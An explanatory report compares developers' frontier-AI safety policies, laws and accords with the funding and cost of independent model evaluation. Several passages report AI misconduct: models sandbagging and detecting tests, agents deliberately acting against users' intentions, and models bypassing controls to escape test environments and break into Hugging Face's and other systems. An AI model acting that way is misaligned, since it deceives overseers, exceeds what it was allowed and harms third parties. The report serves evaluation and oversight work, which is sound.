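# Funding independent evaluation of frontier AI, compared with announced safety policies

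## Who tests frontier models and who promises to

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction. Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms test them too, usually with access that the developer grants. Most of the large developers have also published safety policies that set out which risks they test for, at what level they will act, and how.

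A developer's safety policy is separate from the testing of its models, and different people may pay for each. A developer can publish a careful policy and then test its models superficially. Even if a nonprofit tests a model thoroughly, it may have no say in what the developer does next.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. The testers write a set of tasks, give the model tools such as a command line, count how many tasks it completes, and compare the result with a threshold.

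Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on hacking challenges pitched at the level of an experienced security professional. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind judged that the model had met its "alert threshold", a warning level set below the capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which a safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. For cyberattacks, the company sets the capability threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that point, released it, and kept protective measures in place as a precaution.

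Someone has to judge whether a score of "11 of 12" is consistent with "not enough help to add severe harm", because the threshold is written in words and has no numerical cutoff. To connect the two, Google DeepMind's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, and asked specialists what resources each step had required and how much of the step AI might automate.

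The score also depends on how hard the testers try, and a low one may reflect only a weak attempt. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for the tools, prompts, extra training and computing budget that bring out a model's full ability. In early 2024, TIME reported that researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit evaluator, searched for the prompts that produced the best performance, supplied helpful tools, and trained the model further on the skills a task needed. If the model still came nowhere near a dangerous ability, METR could be fairly confident that the released version would not have it either.

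The work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, shows how much the computing budget matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising when the budget ran out, and AISI expected more tokens to raise it further, so the result is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do in that simulation.

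The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. When AISI tested a later checkpoint, a newer saved state of the same model, it finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete. Such differences between versions matter in the Gemini case because Google DeepMind's outside testers had worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. The company did check the final version and found no material change in its abilities.

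Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. A model may, for example, sandbag, which means performing below its ability, perhaps to avoid further scrutiny. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators have to work out how a model that detects the test would behave outside it.

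### Testing a safeguard, reviewing an argument

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring what it does. In a safeguard test, the tester tries to defeat that measure, for example by finding wording that gets past the refusals or getting a forbidden action past the monitors. Capability evaluators often weaken the safeguards before testing, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. A model can therefore score high on dangerous capability and still be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards hold, which has to be tested separately.

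Outside evaluators also do a third kind of work, reviewing the reasoning in developers' risk reports, which may involve no testing. Some developers publish these reports periodically to present arguments about the risks from their models and internal practices. METR did all three kinds of work in 2026. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about sabotage and about automated research. A statement that METR "looked at" a model could refer to any of these, and they support different conclusions. For example, a reviewer can find an argument coherent without independently measuring the facts it relies on.

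Evaluators also test how a model tends to behave, rather than what it could do, by looking for lying, cheating or actions that nobody asked for. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it was very difficult to make the results of such tests informative beyond the settings tested. He still thought they could be meaningful, and cited strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

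### What a safety policy commits a developer to

Anthropic's safety policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Bengio and colleagues write that such policies typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer says it will take certain measures if a model reaches a certain threshold. METR prototyped the approach, and many developers later adopted policies built on it. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025.

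The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, divides this kind of commitment into three parts in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): firms specify the point at which a model's abilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards, determine from evidence whether a model has reached it, and work out which safeguards are sufficient.

A developer might promise a test and run a weak version of it, or run a good test and release the model whatever the score. It can also take precautions that no score requires. Google DeepMind kept its protective measures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Gemini 3 Pro, although the model did not reach the alert threshold in that area. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that threshold, and for a time the company could not rule out that it had also reached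 the capability threshold. Further analysis satisfied the company that it had not.

Between those two models, however, Google DeepMind revised its framework to weigh the additional harm a model might do in the real world, where previously it had concentrated on capability alone. The new method may well be better, but someone outside the company would need results under both methods to know how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new method. Developers revise these policies fairly often. Google DeepMind, for example, issued its first version in May 2024 and its fourth, numbered 3.1, in April 2026.

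In the Gemini case, Google DeepMind wrote the threshold, ran its own tests and decided what the results meant. It also brought in outside groups, which used their own methods. The company then compared their findings with its own and published a summary, which attributes the chemical and biological results only to "third party evaluator(s)". People outside the company cannot easily tell how independent this testing was.

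### The testers

An outside evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. An outside evaluation is independent if the developer does not control its funding, its method or the publication of its findings. Many outside evaluations do not meet all three conditions.

Developers' own staff test models throughout development. They have the earliest access and can repeat a test whenever the model changes. They sometimes use tests that outsiders wrote. Google DeepMind, for example, ran a virology troubleshooting test from the nonprofit SecureBio on Gemini 3 Pro. A test written by outsiders is harder to dismiss as a company's own invention, but the company still runs it and reports the score.

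Governments have set up their own testing bodies. AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and builds its own tests. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses largely on national security risks, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has contracted METR for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks. NPR reported that EU law recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

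Most of the specialist evaluators are small nonprofits. METR focuses on what AI agents can do without supervision and whether they might act against their developers' intentions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses free model access that they provide. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Transluce studies model behaviour and builds tools for examining it. SecureBio tests models for knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

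Commercial firms sell related services. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities. Vals AI builds tests of how models perform industry-specific tasks, and grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture, the consulting group, entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Even with these firms, the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR, probably the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

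### From informal pilots to a public issue

METR began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing these tests. It was then called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. Its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. The testers had no right to publish what they found, and nobody formally expected their findings to inform a release decision. They could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version that OpenAI released.

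In July 2023, seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Some of these called for third-party oversight, but they did not specify who would do the auditing, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press. That December, ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR. A few months later its policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready", and an official at the US AI Safety Institute admitted that her agency did not have all the answers. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share models with the institute, which would give them feedback on safety, The Verge reported.

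Outside testing interested mainly specialists until 2026, when it drew wider attention, largely because of what AI agents did during tests. In May, METR published an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On June 2, an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch (Fortune, 2026).

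Then in July, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. An outside test timed to a product launch would not have covered that model. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and in August Meta became the third major developer to report such a breach, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Fortune*. All three breaches happened during testing. Capability evaluations deliberately let a model use its most dangerous capabilities, so whoever runs one also needs secure facilities to contain the model.

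METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident separately from the company, and METR later examined Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, an outside evaluator's staff who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. It named Accenture as the first evaluator and said it was discussing pilots of parts of the arrangement with METR and other nonprofit evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, and at the end of September the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside audits, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

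CNBC reported that Anthropic acknowledged at the time that embedded evaluators had no agreed standards for access or reporting, and that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Support for outside testing had become widespread before anyone had settled how to pay for it. The remaining questions are how much governments, donors and developers spend on testing frontier models, how much of that testing is independent, and whether developers' published policies are being used in place of measurements that nobody has made.

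## How to list what a safety policy promises to measure

To check whether a developer kept its promises to test a model, a reader first needs those promises in a form that someone could check. Most safety policies mix them with aims, background and advice to other companies. One way to sort them out is to draw up a table with a row for each promise and a column for each of these entries:

- the risk, such as help with making biological weapons
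- the threshold, in the developer's own words
- the test whose result would show that a model had crossed it
- how often the developer runs the test
- who runs it
- what the developer publishes
- what the developer must do if a model crosses the threshold

If the policy does not supply an entry, the cell stays empty, even if the company does the thing in practice, because the company could stop without breaking a promise.

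It helps to copy a policy's verbs exactly because they affect how easily each promise can be checked. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company "will publish" a risk report every three to six months, but it will "work toward a practice" of seeking outside review. A reader can easily tell whether a risk report is late, but it is much harder to tell when Anthropic has failed to work toward outside review.

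Each row also needs a version number and a date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of them changed the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Anthropic's policy as a list

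Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, contains a table that is a convenient starting point but easy to misread. It covers four capability thresholds. A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can stand in for the few specialists who can develop new ones. The other two cover models with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, and models that automate research in key fields.

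For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The recommendations don't belong in a list of what the policy promises, because Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The column for tests stays almost empty. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy, in September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it began requiring an argument, backed by evidence, that a model was still far enough from the threshold. The company said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change left outsiders unable to say in advance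 what result would mean a model had crossed the threshold.

The policy has more detail on who does the work and when. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. It covers all publicly deployed models and some that Anthropic uses only internally, and includes evaluation results. Anthropic promises a separate analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

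The entry for what must follow has changed most. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

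Since rewriting its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic has made firm promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. One is when it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. In all other cases, it promises safeguards and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and reserves the right to pause.

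Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company's new policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this among several of Calvin's complaints. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic may be right about competition, but Calvin's description fits the policy's text. In most situations, the company must now explain itself after a bad test result, instead of stopping as it once had to.

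### A promise that converts into a test, and one that does not

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It runs a "bug bounty" that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a Roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. Here is that goal beside the threshold for automated research.

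| Entry | Jailbreak goal | Automated-research threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | People get past safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | AI speeds up AI research, and other dangers arrive very quickly |
| Threshold | Internal methods match or beat all bounty participants together | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation |
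| Test | Compare the two sets of jailbreaks | None specified |
| Timing | By 1 January 2027 | No fixed testing interval; a risk report every three to six months |
| Who runs it | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Published | An update on whether it met the goal | A redacted risk report |
| What must follow | Anthropic sets a new goal | More work on security, monitoring and alignment; outside review in some cases |

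The jailbreak goal is easy to turn into a row because it has a comparison, a deadline and an outcome that could have been a failure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. Those bounties targeted its biological weapons classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The goal also named chemical weapons, so a reader with the row would know to ask about them. Anthropic graded its own work, and it describes Roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

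The arithmetic behind the automated-research threshold makes it look more precise than it is. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a developer would need roughly 81-fold growth in a single year to meet the definition.

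Whoever applies the definition has to choose a measure of overall AI ability, because the policy does not name one. They then have to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and compare the current pace with both that estimate and the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase. A doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it, and nobody can test an expectation in advance.

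Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

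Precise promises are risky for a company because outsiders can see when it breaks them. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said the delay had allowed better testing. It then lengthened the interval to six months, which may well have improved the tests. However, the current policy sets deadlines for reports and analyses but no interval for the evaluations themselves.

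### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts the most dangerous abilities into three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The entries for the risk and the required response are therefore fairly easy to write.

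The threshold and the test are harder to list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague". The threshold depends on a model "automating" attacks, but AI might make human attackers far more dangerous before it could automate their work. The critique also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse were working.

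The wording of the cyberattack thresholds became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding, along with the Hugging Face break-in, as a reason to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. In a separate account of its response, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model's abilities. This promise fills only part of a row, because OpenAI named the model and the subject of the tests but did not specify which organisations would run them or what they could publish.

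Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning evaluations to see whether a model is approaching one. These evaluations have alert thresholds, and Gemini 3 Pro met the one for hacking. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the company then assesses the model's abilities as a whole and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. An outsider can check that the company made this decision, but the policy does not give a score that determines it.

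Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. It also merges the sections on misaligned AI and automated AI research, so rows copied from the September 2025 version need checking against the new text. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

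### Outside testing and its budget

Google DeepMind promises on its page about the framework to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", to "help inform and guide the approach". Nobody can test whether it keeps this promise, because the company decides when outside help is appropriate, and outsiders can inform and guide an approach without running an evaluation. Google DeepMind used outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro, but this wording would have allowed it to use none.

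OpenAI's framework provides for outside capability testing if the company thinks a deployment warrants deeper tests and suitable testers are available. Anthropic likewise promises external evaluations only "as appropriate".

Anthropic commits itself more firmly to outside *review*. It must obtain a full review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The policy's summary table lists the review but omits the redaction condition, though the table is only an overview, according to a footnote. Anthropic's leaders, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees that helps govern the company) judge whether a report is that heavily redacted. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

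Reviewers would see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. They would assess the report's evidence and reasoning, which may not involve testing a model. Anthropic also promises to commission a third party, about once a year, to check whether the company followed its own procedures. That check will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass it with weak evaluations delivered on time.

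Some promises appear only in announcements. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. It wants such evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The July policy does not mention embedded evaluators, so the company could change this arrangement without amending the policy. The arrangement therefore needs a separate row, marked with the announcement's date.

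None of the three policies sets a budget for internal or external testing. The closest was a rule in Anthropic's first policy about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort that likely adversaries would make. The current policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" but gives no figure.

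Other developers' policies share much of this design. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) counts twelve published policies. Their common core is a set of if-then commitments built on thresholds, evaluations and stronger safeguards. Support for outside oversight is much weaker. In a summary of three policies, METR writes that all of them "express intentions to explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards, which might "potentially assist with evaluations". An intention to explore something would leave most of its row in the table above blank. None of the three policies examined here makes a binding promise of outside tests with a date and a named tester.

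### Joint commitments and laws

Developers have also made joint promises, and governments have turned parts of the policies into law. The same table works for these commitments, none of which sets a testing budget.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to assess their models' risks, but would consider outside evaluations only as appropriate. The firmest duty was therefore to publish a document, and some signatories did not meet it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not yet published a framework, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

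The European Union has the most demanding rules on testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models.

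A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. The second exception matters in a field of a few dozen organisations, because a shortage of evaluators could excuse the developers who most need them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

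California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer does not follow its own framework.

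This gives companies a reason to choose carefully which document they offer as their legal framework. Anthropic handles requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and Calvin complains that its version contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU code, and applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Anyone listing a developer's promises should therefore note which document each one comes from, because breaking a promise in the legal framework may lead to a fine, while breaking one that appears only in a voluntary policy may damage only the company's reputation.

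New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. It does not require outside testing either.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest of these commitments. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

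Each company agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The auditor must assess the company's safeguards, specifically whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company must use its own controls to monitor what its models can do, but the auditor does not have to measure those abilities independently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but the clause on auditors does not specify a level of access.

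The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes that flexibility. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise. Acting would be easier if the company had missed a deadline than if its audit had been superficial.

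The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to check the controls against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit of any size.

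## What an adequate evaluation costs

None of these commitments includes a testing budget, so anyone who wants to know whether a developer tested enough has to work out what adequate testing would cost. A capability evaluation has five main costs: designing the tasks, running the model on them, paying people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, employing experts to run the tests and interpret the results, and keeping the model in a secure facility.

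### Running the model

The cost of model use is a simple product:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose an evaluator sets 200 tasks, lets the model attempt each one 10 times, allows 5 million tokens per attempt and pays $10 per million tokens. The 2,000 attempts use 10 billion tokens and cost $100,000. If each attempt uses 100 million tokens, as AISI allowed in its simulated attack on a corporate network, the cost rises to $2 million. All these inputs are assumptions, and the price is the least certain. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists one model at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, and another at $0.10 and $0.40.

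Some published costs are higher than those in the example, and others are lower. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000. Their logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, so they spent roughly $16 per million tokens, but the average attempt used only about 115,000 tokens and cost less than $2.

Long attempts can be much cheaper per token. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. At the example's price, an attempt that used all 50 million tokens would have cost $500. The difference is probably partly due to many attempts ending early. Agents also reread their earlier work at every step, and developers often charge less for text a model has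 recently processed. At AISI's average, 2,000 attempts would cost $20,000.

Some benchmarks cost far more per task. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one pass at about $9,500, including grading by another model. Ten passes would cost $95,000, almost as much as the example, which has ten times as many tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 to run a frontier model once through a set of coding tasks. The example's $100,000 is therefore a plausible order of magnitude, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

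### People and tasks

A score of 50% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR therefore times skilled people on its tasks and uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. If three people each spend eight hours on each of 200 tasks, at $100 an hour, this human baseline costs $480,000, nearly five times the cost of the cheaper version of the model runs.

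These assumptions are not excessive. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs to do it. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

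The cost of designing tasks is harder to estimate. Setting up one existing benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software to do it, and writing new tasks takes longer. The hardest tasks may also require expensive information. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

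Tasks also become less useful as models learn to solve them. In January, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of long ones, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, calls the larger set "nearly saturated". A critique called *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR had the money to add longer tasks and asked why it had not. A METR researcher replied that long tasks are hard to make and that money is only part of the difficulty. He wrote that models had partly saturated one new set while METR and the research group Epoch AI were still developing it.

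The table adds the cost of an assumed team of four experts for three months. It leaves out task design and secure facilities because their cost depends heavily on the subject and on how many evaluations share them.

| Item | Assumptions | Short attempts (5 million tokens) | Long attempts (100 million tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model use | 200 tasks × 10 attempts, $10 per million tokens | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
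| Human comparison | 200 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $100 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Expert staff | 4 people × 3 months, at $300,000 a year each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | | $880,000 | $2,780,000 |

An evaluator can reuse the human results for the next model if the tasks are still hard enough. A second evaluation with the same tasks would then cost $400,000 or $2.3 million.

### What the number of tasks buys

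The 200 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluator might have set. If a model solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

Another 200 tasks of the same kind could easily have produced a score of 45% or 55%. Halving the interval would require four times as many tasks and raise the cost of the human comparison from $480,000 to $1.92 million.

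More attempts at the same tasks are no substitute. They show more precisely how often the model solves those 200 tasks, but they add no information about tasks that the evaluator left out. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W ÷ k) ÷ n

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only W. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, W is zero and the interval stays at 7 points however many attempts the evaluator buys. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, ten attempts per task narrow the interval to about 4.4 points, and an unlimited number would narrow it only to 4.0. Doubling the number of tasks instead, with ten attempts at each, would bring it down to 3.1.

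The total number of tasks can also be misleading, because tasks far below a model's level add almost no information about its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 METR tasks that take people less than four minutes, so its estimated time horizon depended on a few long tasks. METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. When METR added long tasks in January, the upper bound for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

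Imprecision of this kind is common. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compares the agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost on seven agent benchmarks. In 27 of 35 comparisons between one such agent and a more expensive one, the benchmark had too few tasks to establish that the improvement in accuracy was real.

When testing for a dangerous ability, an evaluator may care more about rare successes than about the average success rate. If a model makes one attempt at each of 200 representative tasks and fails every time, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 1.5%. That may not be reassuring if an attacker can try thousands of times.

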